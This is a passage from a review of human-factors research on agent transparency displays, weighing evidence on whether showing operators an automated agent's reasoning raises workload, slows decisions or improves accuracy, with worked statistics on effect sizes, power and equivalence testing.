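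This result can be reconciled with the large benefit that Sargent and colleagues found. Ten studies give a less precise average than 81, so the smaller analysis could have missed a real benefit. Adding one type of information is also a smaller change than some of those in the larger pool, so it could well have a smaller effect. Rajabiyazdi also objects that Sargent and colleagues did not specify a basis for comparing their studies. Her result leaves the average benefit uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

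She had pooled only task performance in her meta-analysis, although she had also identified experiments that measured workload (24 according to one slide, 20 according to another). She had yet to pool the results for workload, trust and situation awareness, or to assess publication bias and the quality of the studies. Her meta-analysis therefore does not show whether transparency raises workload.

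Her method would suit workload well, however, because it addresses what a designer most wants to know. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect across studies. A designer with one new system needs a range for the effect in that system, which is called a prediction interval:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t depends on the number of studies (2.31 for ten). For the ten imaginary workload experiments, SE is about 0.135 and τ about 0.40, which gives a range from −0.97 to +0.97. The next display might lower or raise workload by nearly a full standard deviation. Running more experiments would shrink SE but not τ, which reflects real differences between displays and tasks. To narrow the range substantially, researchers have to find out what causes those differences.

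Rajabiyazdi similarly found little evidence that designers can apply transparency anywhere and expect it to improve performance. According to the abstract of her talk, published by TorCHI, different ways of implementing transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar contexts. In 2019, for example, Adhikari and colleagues found that people who saw more of a machine-learning system's reasoning performed worse but reported understanding it better.

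Rajabiyazdi's own experiment offers a little direct evidence on workload. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine-learning model. The display explained the advice with a graph of the most influential measurements, a set of decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that explaining the advice improved workload, trust, reliance or performance, whereas the vehicle graphs in Western Australia reduced workload.

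Incomplete reporting, which Rajabiyazdi lists among the limits of her analysis, is also a problem for anyone who pools the workload experiments. A team that finds no difference in workload may report only that the result was not significant and omit the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. If many such studies are left out, the pool keeps the clear rises and falls in workload but loses the small effects between them. The estimate of τ would then be too high, and the effect of transparency on workload would look less predictable than it is.

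## The case that transparency has real costs in time and attention

An average across experiments can hide a burden that only some displays impose, so the experiments in which researchers found one deserve a closer look. The burden may appear in operators' workload ratings, in their response times, or in how much they look at and think about the agent's display, and these don't have to change together.

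Stowers and colleagues found that participants in a base-defence task made better decisions with the fuller displays and did not report a significant rise in workload, but responded more slowly. A designer who looked only at the accuracy scores and questionnaires would have missed the delay.

People who stress the demands on operators' time and attention can therefore accept most of the evidence that transparency improves decisions. They dispute that the improvement comes without those demands and that adding still more information keeps helping.

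### Ratings of workload

The evidence from ratings is thin. NASA-TLX scores rose in only one of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In that study, by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues, people supervised a ground robot and put it back on its track whenever it strayed. The robot sent them text messages. The shorter ones described what it had detected and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The longer ones added the purpose of the turn, which was to avoid a collision.

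Most of the rise came from the rating for physical demand, which is odd because the researchers had changed only the wording of messages. They suggested that participants may have counted the extra reading as physical work. That's possible, but extra reading should raise the ratings for mental demand or time pressure at least as clearly. Participants also had a manual job to do. If the messages drew their eyes away from the robot, they may have noticed its errors later and had to steer more, in which case the extra physical work was real but resulted from diverted attention.

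A rise in physical demand alone also has a limited effect on the overall score. Under the standard weighting, if a participant picks physical demand in only one of the 15 pairs, a 15-point increase in that rating adds one point to the overall score.

The convoy experiment, reported in full in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), gives another reason for caution. Each of three groups of 20 participants saw a different message. Physical demand averaged about 18 out of 100 in the group that saw both the agent's reason and the age of the information behind it, and 11 in the group that saw only the reason. These two messages differed by a few words, so the extra reading is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference was of borderline significance and was one of many comparisons, so chance could well explain it.

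Wright and colleagues predicted that workload would rise with each addition, but overall ratings did not differ between the groups. Guznov and colleagues' result is therefore isolated, although it fits their conclusion that greater transparency had both benefits and limitations. They also tested messages that described the robot and its supervisor as "we", which were ineffective and possibly harmful.

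### Attention to the display

In the 2017 squad-member experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants' eye fixations on the display lasted longer when it had additional symbols for the robot's motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Van de Merwe and colleagues count this result as an increase in workload.

But a display that explains a robot's behaviour can help people only if they look at it and think about what it shows. Bhaskara reports that in a related 2016 experiment, participants had better situation awareness when they could see the robot's reasons and predictions. If people look longer and understand more, the extra looking is part of how the display works. It is a problem when they learn nothing useful from it or when they needed to be looking somewhere else.

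Fixation length can't distinguish these cases. Wright and colleagues note that long fixations can accompany deep thought or a difficult search, and that people watching for rare events may stare because they are bored. In their first experiment, the average fixation lasted 265 milliseconds with the bare recommendation, 289 with the reason, and 266 with the reason and the age of the information. The group with the longest fixations was best at judging the agent's advice, as one would expect if the looking was useful. However, the differences in fixation length weren't significant, and the researchers had complete eye data for only 12 people in each group. Mercado and colleagues had found no change in fixations either, so the squad-member result is also an isolated one.

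In their 2020 review, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft warned of a possible drawback of transparency because of a finding on pupil size, which also comes from a single study. Interest can widen pupils as much as effort does, and viewing angle and distance from the screen affect the measurement. Added text or graphics may also change a display's brightness, so researchers would at least need to match it across displays before attributing wider pupils to mental effort. In the first convoy experiment, pupils were if anything narrower with more information, averaging 3.71 mm with the bare recommendation and 3.46 mm with the fullest message, though again the difference was not significant.

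A stronger version of the argument is that time spent on the agent's reasons is time away from the vehicle or plant that the agent controls. The nuclear control room crews who had separate displays for the agent's activities, for example, noticed fewer deviations in the plant. In the convoy task, however, participants found about 45 threats on average whichever message they received. Attention to an explanation is therefore a problem only if something else needed that attention, and a few words beside a recommendation may take too little of it to matter.

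### Slower responses

The evidence that transparency slows operators down is clearer, though much of it comes from one experiment. Stowers and colleagues compared a map of vehicles and proposed routes with two fuller displays, one that added the agent's reasoning and one that added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. Response times increased, probably because people needed time to process the added information. The researchers describe the loss of efficiency as small.

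The obvious reply is that a slower decision may be a better one, as it was for Stowers and colleagues' participants. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. If both costs are in seconds, a fuller display saves time overall when

Δp × L > Δt,

where Δp is the increase in the share of correct decisions, L is the time that a wrong decision wastes, and Δt is the delay on every decision. Suppose a display raises accuracy from 80% to 86% and adds three seconds. If sending the wrong vehicle wastes ten minutes, the display saves 36 seconds per decision on average and costs three. If the operator can correct a wrong choice in 30 seconds, it saves 1.8 seconds and still costs three. The break-even point is a mistake that wastes 50 seconds. Many real mistakes cost lives or equipment as well as time, which favours the slower display, but the delay may also do more harm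 than the clock alone suggests.

People who spend longer considering an automated aid's reasoning don't always make better decisions. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered evidence over a series of moves to identify a hostile ship and diagnose its behaviour, with help from an automated aid. Their response times indicated that they had processed the aid's reasoning, but their accuracy did not improve.

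The researchers consider several reasons for this. When participants picked the right ship, they also diagnosed its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so they may have needed the aid only to point them to the ship. An explanation of its behaviour would then have repeated what they could already see. They may also have been using so much of their working memory to keep track of earlier moves that they had little left for interpreting the aid's reasons. These possibilities call for different remedies. A designer could drop a redundant explanation, but might keep a demanding one and display the earlier moves so that nobody has to remember them.

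In several other experiments, more information did not slow people down. In the first convoy experiment, decisions took an average of 7.6 seconds with the recommendation alone, 7.5 with the reason added, and 8.1 with both the reason and the age of the information. Wright and colleagues had expected a steady increase, but the differences were not significant. The lack of a delay is more informative because the simulation paused once participants had acknowledged the agent's suggestion, so they could take as long as they liked.

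In the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, the fuller display has tended to save time. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants made correct decisions faster with high transparency, by 0.42 of a standard deviation. Workload ratings also fell, but only by 0.16 to 0.20. Among participants who also saw how confident the Recommender was in its advice, the gain in speed was not significant. However, the researchers found no interaction between transparency and confidence information, so their data don't support the conclusion that the confidence information used up the time the graphs had saved.

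Practice may also affect how much time transparency adds. In the first of the two 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, decision times did not differ between low and high transparency, and participants in every condition were faster in the second block of missions than in the first. Most participants in these studies had only just learned the task, so some of the delay that Stowers and colleagues observed could come from unfamiliarity with the display. An operator who uses it every day might lose less time.

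### When the fullest display did worse

In the cases so far, transparency took more time or attention, but performance improved or, at worst, stayed the same. The most serious argument against transparency comes from cases where people made worse decisions with the fullest display than with a simpler one. The first convoy experiment is the best-documented of these.

| Average result | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
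|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Rated time pressure, 0 to 100 | 56 | 62 | 46 |
| Rated frustration, 0 to 100 | 49 | 49 | 34 |
| Trust in the agent, 12 to 84 | 59 | 54 | 62 |

Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted wrong advice about half the time. The second and third groups differed significantly in wrong acceptances but not in correct decisions overall, because participants who saw the age also rejected slightly fewer good recommendations.

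Wright and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They expected performance to rise and then fall as information increased, much as it does with stress. They attributed the fall to overload, which they expected would also raise workload and lengthen decision times, but neither effect appeared. The participants who saw the age of the information didn't seem overloaded, since they felt less hurried and less frustrated than those who saw only the reason, and they trusted the agent more.

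Wright and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the added item was ambiguous. An operator can check a message about dense fog against the map and the messages from command, but it isn't clear how to use the fact that the information arrived six hours ago. The fog may have cleared, which would be a reason to keep to the original route, or the agent may have had nothing newer because nothing had changed. A precise number can also make advice look better supported than it is, which would be consistent with the higher trust.

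Other details of the results suggest that the problem was ambiguity rather than too much information. In the group that saw the age, wrong acceptances took 7.9 seconds on average, nearly as long as correct rejections, which took 8.1 seconds. People who had given up because there was too much information would probably have accepted faster. The group's scores were also uneven, with six of its 20 members getting all 18 decisions right. Those six made up half of the perfect scorers in the whole experiment. A few more words should burden most readers about equally, whereas an item with no clear meaning could help those who interpret it correctly and mislead the rest. These comparisons involve small numbers of people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

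In a second experiment, participants could see hazards on the suggested route as well as on the original one. Wright and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the surroundings could reduce some of the harm. If the amount of information had caused the harm, adding more should have increased it. Showing the age of the information still seemed to encourage people to accept advice uncritically, with poorer performance and shorter decision times. Showing the agent's reasons alone no longer had much effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. An ambiguous item explains these results better than too much text does, although the shorter decision times could also mean that some participants had more information than they wanted to examine.

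The other cases are harder to interpret. In the 2015 checkpoint experiment, participants used more fuel when the display included the agent's predictions. Predictions are not obviously ambiguous, so too much information is a more natural explanation. But fuel is only one measure of a good route, and some participants may have used more of it to get a benefit that the agent had predicted. In the 2016 squad-member experiment, according to Bhaskara, reasons and predictions improved situation awareness, but not when the display also included uncertainty. That display contained more information than the others and was less definite, so either too much information or ambiguity could explain the result.

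Mercado and colleagues' results count against a simple limit on the amount of information, since participants rejected wrong advice most often with the fullest display, which also added information about uncertainty. This information referred to particular weaknesses in a plan, and participants had a second plan to compare it with, whereas participants in the convoy task had to work out for themselves what an old report implied. Even so, people may react differently to similar information. Uncertainty information raised usability ratings in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and lowered them in the early experiment by Stowers and colleagues.

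Researchers could test whether the problem is quantity or ambiguity by making the message both longer and clearer. For example, they might add to the message that fog in this area usually lifts within three hours, so a six-hour-old report is probably out of date. People should do worse with the longer message if quantity is the problem, and better if ambiguity is.

### The argument from limited mental capacity

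The idea of overload rests on a general argument about working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Its limit is commonly estimated at about four items. An operator who is comparing two routes and remembering an order from command may have little room left for the agent's reasons. Those reasons improve the decision up to a point, but beyond it they displace something the operator needed. If this argument is right, a moderate amount of information is best, and that amount is lower for people who are busy or have less working memory.

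Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical theory in which explanations lead people to question their own judgement as well as the machine's. This self-questioning uses up mental resources. As those resources run down, people feel less in control of the decision and eventually stop using the system's help. In their theory, it doesn't matter whether an explanation is correct, because even a correct one takes effort to process.

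Their model represents a person's sense of control as a quantity A that drifts up or down over time with random fluctuations:

dA = μ(I) A dt + σ A dW, with μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI².

Here, I is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5, μ is the average rate of growth or decline, and the term with dW adds the fluctuations. Because of the squared term, each further addition of information lowers μ by more than the one before. With the values that Margondai and Mouloua chose (μ₀ = 0.10, β = 0.05, γ = 0.01), μ is +0.04 at an information level of 1 and −0.26 at a level of 4. It turns negative at a level of about 1.5, above which the sense of control tends to fall.

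People disengage when A reaches a lower boundary B, which is lower for those with more working memory. Starting from A = 1, with σ = 0.20 and B = 0.5 for someone who can hold four items, the average time until they disengage at a level of 4 is

ln(1/0.5) / (σ²/2 − μ) = 0.69 / (0.02 + 0.26) ≈ 2.5 units.

Margondai and Mouloua set one unit at about ten minutes, which gives 25 minutes. The figure is about 13 minutes for someone who can hold two items and 43 for someone who can hold six.

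All these times come from a simulation rather than from observing people. The 5,000 "users" in each test condition are random paths generated from the model's own equations. The average path matched the theoretical curve to within 2%, which confirms that the simulation agrees with the formula but cannot show that anyone's sense of control follows such a curve. Margondai and Mouloua also wrote the rise and fall in performance into their formula for decision quality and chose β and γ to reproduce it, so it isn't a finding of the simulation.

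That formula also seems inconsistent with their results. With their parameters, decision quality is 10 × I × exp(−0.04I²), which peaks when I is about 3.5, but their results table puts the peak at 2. They don't explain the difference, though the table may account for people who have already disengaged. Designers shouldn't treat either number as a recommended amount of information.

The human evidence they cite concerns the kind of explanation as much as its amount. In research with physicians, they report, explanations of how a system works in general took a lot of mental effort and led to 55% performance, while explanations of individual outputs took little effort and led to 81% to 87%. That supports the claim that some explanations take a lot of effort to use, but it doesn't establish that people deplete a reserve of control as they read.

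The model is more useful for its predictions. If it is right, people with less working memory should stop using a highly transparent system sooner, and differences between people should grow during a session. Margondai and Mouloua say they are running an experiment that varies the complexity of explanations and measures working memory. They also recommend systems that adjust transparency to the user's current state, giving more information when people feel in control and less when they are worn down. In their simulations, this policy produced an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for maximum transparency and 4.1 for none. So even in a model that assumes explanations wear people down, maximum transparency led to better decisions than none, although 96% of the simulated users eventually disengaged.

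Designers need data from people to set such a system's thresholds. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a suitable experiment, in which a robot searched buildings for gunmen and recommended what armour to wear. With low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. Each participant worked at all three levels in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's trust and workload across them. Participants had to inspect the images themselves, which almost certainly took longer than reading a bar, but doing so could reveal a gunman the robot had missed.

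## The case that display design decides the cost

The danger bar and the thermal images in that experiment differed in the type of information they gave as well as the amount, and three more bars might have been easier to use than a single image. Researchers who see display design as the deciding factor start from differences like this one. They think the effect of transparency on workload depends less on the amount of information than on which information the display contains, what form it takes and where it appears. Depending on its design, a display can increase or reduce the time and effort the operator needs.

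The idea is older than the SAT model. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Christoffersen and Woods argued in 2002 that operators should be able to follow changes in an agent's state, so they can anticipate what comes next and recognise anything abnormal from its pattern. Recognising a pattern often takes less effort than working through even a short list of facts.

The levels of the SAT model describe kinds of information and leave the presentation to the designer. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, found that designers had done this inconsistently. Some displays repeated information at several levels or put it at the wrong one. Skraaning and colleagues also describe the workload results from this research as weak. A mixture of good and bad displays would produce weak results,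 but so would displays that have no effect on workload.

### Beside the component or on a separate screen

The nuclear power experiments offer the sharpest contrast between two ways of placing the information. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports experiments in which licensed crews worked in a simulator of a complete plant. In the first two, the automation acted on individual components. It included controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met.

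With this sort of automation, an operator may not be able to see that an interlock is holding a valve shut. The operator then sees only that the valve doesn't respond, and has to find out whether the valve, its controller or something else is responsible. When the researchers added the missing information to the component displays, operators rated their tasks as less complex and responded faster. Perceived complexity isn't quite the same as workload, but the faster responses make it more likely that the displays saved operators some work.

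In the third experiment, an agent carried out the step-by-step procedures that crews use to run a plant, and separate displays showed its activity. Crews missed more deviations in the plant without reporting more workload. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about applying the transparency principle to such agents.

Placement could explain both results. An operator dealing with a pump is already looking at its display, so an indicator beside it takes almost no extra looking and shows the automation's action next to its effect. A separate display is one more place to look. An operator who looks at it for three seconds in every thirty has a tenth less time for the plant, but may feel no busier, because the total amount of looking is the same. That would produce the pattern in the third experiment.

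However, the researchers changed the type of agent along with the placement. An agent that executes whole procedures has more to report than a valve controller, and its reports are harder to attach to any single component. It also changes the crew's job. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that transparency across a whole work system can alter roles, the division of tasks and teamwork in unplanned ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare two displays for the same plant-wide agent, one showing its actions beside the components it operates and the other on a separate screen. If detection recovered with the first display, placement would be the likely cause.

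The wider literature gives some support to the emphasis on placement. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with the task, the type of agent and how far designers had integrated the transparency information into the main displays. They advise designers to consider such integration. But their review includes the nuclear experiments, so it is only partly independent evidence.

A designer can also spare operators the work of reading a display by showing nothing. Skraaning and colleagues consider whether fail-safe automation could run invisibly in the background to free up operators' capacity. They also discuss the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose developers deliberately made one automatic function, MCAS, invisible to pilots. An invisible function adds no workload while it works, but if it fails, the crew has to diagnose a system they may not know is acting, when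 they have the least time to do so. Average workload during routine operation would be lower with the invisible design, but that average would not include the extra work during a failure.

### More on the display, less work

Three experiments on the uninhabited vehicle task changed the display but kept the agent's job and the operator's role the same, so they test the effect of the display's content more cleanly than the nuclear studies do. In all three, people reported less workload and made correct decisions faster with the fuller display. The effect sizes below are comparable because all of them were calculated by dividing by the spread of people's scores.

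| Experiment | Participants | Sparser display | Fuller display | Fall in workload | Time saved on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | Final scores | Final scores and the sums behind them | 4.6 points out of 100 (d = 0.31) | 4.5 seconds (d = 0.81) |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | Weightings only | Weightings, scores and sums | 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 10 (d = 0.18) | 1.0 second (d = 0.31) |
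| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 142 | Final scores | Final scores and the sums behind them | 6.4 points out of 100 (d = 0.48) | 4.2 seconds (d = 0.80) |

The more striking result comes from the two experiments by Gegoff and colleagues, in which decisions took over four seconds less with the fuller display, even though there was more to read. That is hard to explain if each extra item adds to the operator's work. The sums helped because they made the scores easier to check.

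In the 2023 experiment, the fuller display also outlined the better vehicle's bar in green, which could have saved some time by itself. Gegoff and colleagues don't mention outlines in describing the 2025 displays, and the time savings in that experiment were about as large, so the sums probably account for most of the effect.

Participants also did not save time simply by agreeing with the agent. In the 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues counted accepting good advice as correct only if the participant also correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. By this standard, participants correctly accepted good advice 94% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the sparser one. They rejected bad advice about equally often with both.

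One result suggests that people may check a dependable agent's calculations less carefully, even when the calculations are clear. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of bad recommendations when the agent was right 65% of the time, but only 65% when it was right 90% of the time. The latter group did about as well as participants who had the same agent with the sparser display, who rejected 67%.

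#### Compared with no added information

Lower workload with one display than with another doesn't show that either is easier than having no such display. The 2025 experiment allows that comparison because it included a group of 46 people who saw neither the graphs nor the enlarged table rows. The other two groups had 48 people each. All three groups did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one.

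Averaged over both sets of missions, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no added information, 19.9 with final scores and 15.7 with the sums as well. NASA-TLX workload scores were 51.3, 59.3 and 52.9, respectively. The display with a moderate amount of information was the most demanding, while the one with the most information had results close to those with no added information. The differences between those last two, 1.5 seconds and 1.6 points, could be due to chance.

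This pattern supports the claim that content matters more than amount, but it gives less support to the claim that good displays lower workload. Participants who saw the sums had a lower workload than those who saw only final scores, largely because the final scores had made the task harder. A list of scores gives the operator something to verify but little help in verifying it. Designers who already show such scores should probably add the sums, but this evidence gives designers who show nothing no reason to expect a six-point fall in workload.

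Even the comparison with the group that had no added information needs some care, because only the two groups with graphs had to report after each mission whether the information had been accurate. Participants probably did much of this checking before they chose a vehicle, so the additional question accounts for some of the extra time and workload. An operator who never has to judge a graph's accuracy might need less time and effort to use it, but would also benefit less from the sums, which make checking easier.

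Of the three experiments, only the 2024 one both compares the full graphs with a display containing almost none of the agent's reasoning and does not require such a judgement. The small fall in workload it found is the more realistic estimate of the graphs' effect in this task.

#### Information without a recommendation

The 2025 experiment also tested whether the information is useful only for justifying advice. Some researchers argue that recommendations discourage people from thinking, and that operators would use the same graphs more carefully to make their own decisions. Gegoff and colleagues found a slight difference in this direction, with participants correctly judging the accuracy of the information 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one.

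The extra scrutiny didn't lead to better choices. Added information improved the choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation (d = 0.50). Without a recommendation, participants who had the graphs also reported more workload than those who didn't (d = 0.44). With a recommendation, the difference in workload was not significant.

The interaction between information and recommendations was not significant for workload or accuracy, so the data don't establish that graphs add workload only when operators get no recommendation. Recommendations didn't change workload on average either. Still, the result suggests that a display can't be judged apart from what the operator has to do with it. Operators may deal with six bars more quickly when the bars support a proposed answer than when operators have to produce the answer themselves.

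#### Where one phrase directs effort

A very small addition to the display can also change how much work people do. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they knew meant 60% and 90%. On average, the labels changed nothing, including workload, but people clearly responded to them from mission to mission. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, rather than highly confident, participants took about three-quarters of a second longer over correct decisions, rated their workload 0.3 points higher and rejected more of the bad advice (74% compared with 64%). They also accepted slightly less of the good advice.

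The two labels appeared equally often, so the extra effort on half the missions balanced the saving on the other half. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the overall result might differ if low confidence were rare. Participants still used the information, shifting their effort towards the missions where the agent was most likely to be wrong, as a designer would want. But their added caution included enough needless doubt that overall accuracy didn't improve.

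### Words or pictures

The Western Australian group credits its results to icons and graphs, which spare operators some reading. A rough estimate suggests this is plausible. For the mission in the first section, a written version of one pair of bars might be: "Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes plus 14 for traffic, or 44. Vehicle 2 needs 42, so it is better." Three such passages of 19 words would take about 14 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, longer than the 11 seconds or so that participants in the 2024 experiment took over the whole decision.

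The same estimate suggests that format should matter much less for short messages. The reason given in the convoy task was only a few words long, and adding it didn't slow people down. The effect of format may therefore depend on length, with text adding much to workload only as the explanation gets longer.

None of the three vehicle experiments tests the explanation, because none compares the same information presented as text and as graphics. In the two by Gegoff and colleagues, both displays used bar graphs, and the one with fewer markings was more demanding, so graphing the information was evidently not enough to make it easy to use. In 2025, Gegoff and colleagues contrasted their own "simple graphical symbols" with complex visualisations as well as text. This broader contrast fits the evidence better but is harder to test, since it's easy to call a display simple after people have done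 well with it.

In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display added graphs and new information at the same time, so its benefit could have come from either. A well-written sentence might have provided some of that benefit.

Comparisons between laboratories don't settle whether display format determines workload. The robot study in which workload rose did use text, and its researchers attributed the increase to the reading. But workload fell when uncrewed aircraft described their remaining abilities, also in text. Two earlier experiments by the Western Australian group, on much the same task as the later ones, found no change in workload, as Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge. So neither text nor graphics affects workload consistently. The studies also differ in so many other ways that format might have had little to do with their results.

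Researchers have compared formats more directly for a narrower kind of information, the certainty of an estimate. Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch in which people judged about equally well from words and from numbers. They also describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people decided whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, and none of these formats helped people use the aid better. These studies concern accuracy, and a single number is quick to read in any format, so they don't rule out that format greatly affects workload when an explanation has many parts. But they are a reason not to assume that changing the format will help.

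Rajabiyazdi's experiment with chemical engineering students addresses the question more directly, but its graph and decision rules contained different information, and 24 participants are too few to detect a modest difference.

A proper test could use the vehicle task with four groups. Two would see only the final scores, one group as bars and the other in sentences, and two would also see the calculations, again with one group per format. If reading is the problem, both text groups should report more workload than the bar groups, and the gap should widen when the calculations are included. If the benefit comes from having the calculations, they should also help people who read them in sentences. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence for showing operators the agent's calculations is much better than the evidence for presenting them graphically.

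### Showing information on request

Operators need more help with some decisions than with others, so a designer might hide the details until an operator asks for them. In principle, operators then get the benefit of an explanation on hard decisions without having to read one on easy ones. Tatasciore and colleagues call this adaptable transparency and tested it in both of their 2025 experiments.

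In the first experiment, participants previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty. In one block of missions they then chose low or high transparency, and in the other they confirmed a level the experimenters had set. In the second experiment, participants began each mission with low transparency and could click to open the full display at any time.

Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or 41% overall, even though doing so caused no delay and hardly any clutter. Participants differed widely. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never opened the full display and 12 always did. Those who varied their choice seem to have done so sensibly. In the first experiment, missions on which people chose high transparency had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest.

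Participants were no better at telling good advice from bad when they chose the transparency level than when it was fixed at either level. In the first experiment, choosing also raised workload. NASA-TLX scores were higher after the block with choices, even though it had 50 missions and the other block had 100. Participants had to click on a level in both blocks, so the extra work probably came from deciding. The second experiment measured workload after every mission instead of once per block, and found no significant difference. Participants in that experiment could also ignore the button, which may have made the choice less of a burden.

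These results make sense because hiding a display helps only when reading it takes more effort than it saves. In the group's pooled results for this task, the full graphs reduce workload on average, so an operator who leaves them closed is often turning down help. People may not realise this, because the effort of reading six bars is obvious, while the arithmetic the bars save is harder to foresee. Showing information only on request might work better for long explanations or on a screen that is already full.

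Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study of the vehicle task that had more encouraging results. Participants who could request information as they needed it chose high transparency on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than participants who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate. However, stepping through every item is a slow way to use any display, so the study shows that operators benefit from being able to skip steps, but not that they benefit from a display that stays hidden until they ask for it.

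The system could instead decide when to show more, so that operators do not have to. A 2025 review of 14 papers in the journal *Safety Science* favours adaptive transparency, in which the amount of information changes with the circumstances. Simulations by Margondai and Mouloua also support this approach, though they rely on assumed values for how people tire.

The first of the 2025 experiments is a reason for caution about such systems. In the block with preset levels, low and high transparency alternated unpredictably from mission to mission, much as they might under a system that adjusts its own display. High transparency saved time only in the second experiment, where each level had its own block. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that constant switching may have kept participants from developing a routine for using the graphs. The six-second preview, which only the first experiment had,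 could also explain the difference, because it let people study the mission before any graphs appeared.

An adaptive display would therefore have to save operators more effort than adjusting to each change requires. A designer could make adjusting easier by keeping every item in a fixed place and changing only whether it is visible. Alternatively, as Tatasciore and colleagues propose, the system could leave the choice to the operator and show an estimate of the mission's difficulty, perhaps based partly on the operator's record on similar missions.

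## Whether a null result on workload shows there is no cost

Many researchers who favour transparency rely on experiments in which workload "did not differ" between displays. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues predicted better accuracy "without costs to decision time or perceived workload". A conventional significance test can't confirm a prediction of no difference. It shows only whether the observed difference would be surprising if the displays were equally demanding. An unsurprising difference may mean that the fuller display adds no work, but it may also mean that the study was too small or the questionnaire too insensitive to detect the extra work. It could also occur because participants never read the added information and so had no extra work to report.

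### How large a rise a study can miss

The power of a study is its chance of producing a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A study with two separate groups of 20 people reaches 80% power only if the effect is at least about 0.9 of a standard deviation. NASA-TLX scores often have a standard deviation of around 17 points between people, so transparency would have to raise workload by about 15 points, taking an average operator from 40 to 55, for the study to have that chance of detecting it.

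Testing the same people with both displays makes a rise in workload much easier to detect. The table gives the smallest rise that each design has an 80% chance of detecting, assuming a standard deviation of 17 points between people and 12 points for the change in each person's score between displays.

| Design | Smallest effect (d) | In NASA-TLX points |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 15 | 1.06 | 18 |
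| Two groups of 20 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Two groups of 64 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 34 people, each using both displays | 0.5 | 6 |
| 88 people, each using both displays | 0.3 | 3.6 |

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also tested 34 people in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, and found no effect on ship navigators' workload. If each navigator used every display and their ratings varied as assumed here, the study had about a 70% chance of missing a true three-point rise.

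### Testing for a negligible difference

To show that any rise in workload is negligible, researchers first have to decide how large a rise they would ignore, called the margin. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data contradict the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin. In practice, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

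Suppose 34 people use both displays and rate the fuller one 2 points higher on average. The changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the researchers have set a margin of 5 points either way. All these numbers are invented. The standard error is 12/√34, or 2.06, and the interval is

2 ± 1.69 × 2.06, or about −1.5 to 5.5.

The interval includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant. It also extends past five points, so the researchers can't call the difference negligible. Most papers would report this result as "no effect on workload", although the data are compatible with a slight fall, no change or a rise of five points.

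With a margin of 6 points, the same data would pass the test. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin before they see the results, ideally basing it on something practical, such as the rise in workload at which operators begin to miss alarms. They also need more participants than they might expect. If the displays were truly equal, about 50 participants would give an 80% chance of passing with the 5-point margin. If the true rise were 2 points, the same chance would require about 100.

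A Bayes factor can also support "no difference" by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In the invented example, the hypothesis of no change predicted the data about 1.8 times as well as a hypothesis of changes of around 5 points in either direction, and about 3.2 times as well as one of changes of around 10. Neither ratio is strong evidence, and the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the alternative hypothesis the researchers choose.

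It isn't clear whether anyone has applied either method to workload in a transparency experiment. The Western Australian group used conventional tests in 2024 and 2025, as did two teams at US Army laboratories in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026).

### Forty-five students and a robot

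Boyce and colleagues had students watch a map on which a robot moved along a route with a squad of soldiers, and answer questions about it. One group of 15 saw icons showing the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. A second group also saw coloured zones marking hazards, such as possible shelling, and areas that would help the robot. The third group saw all this plus a forecast of the robot's state at the end of the route and markings for uncertain zones.

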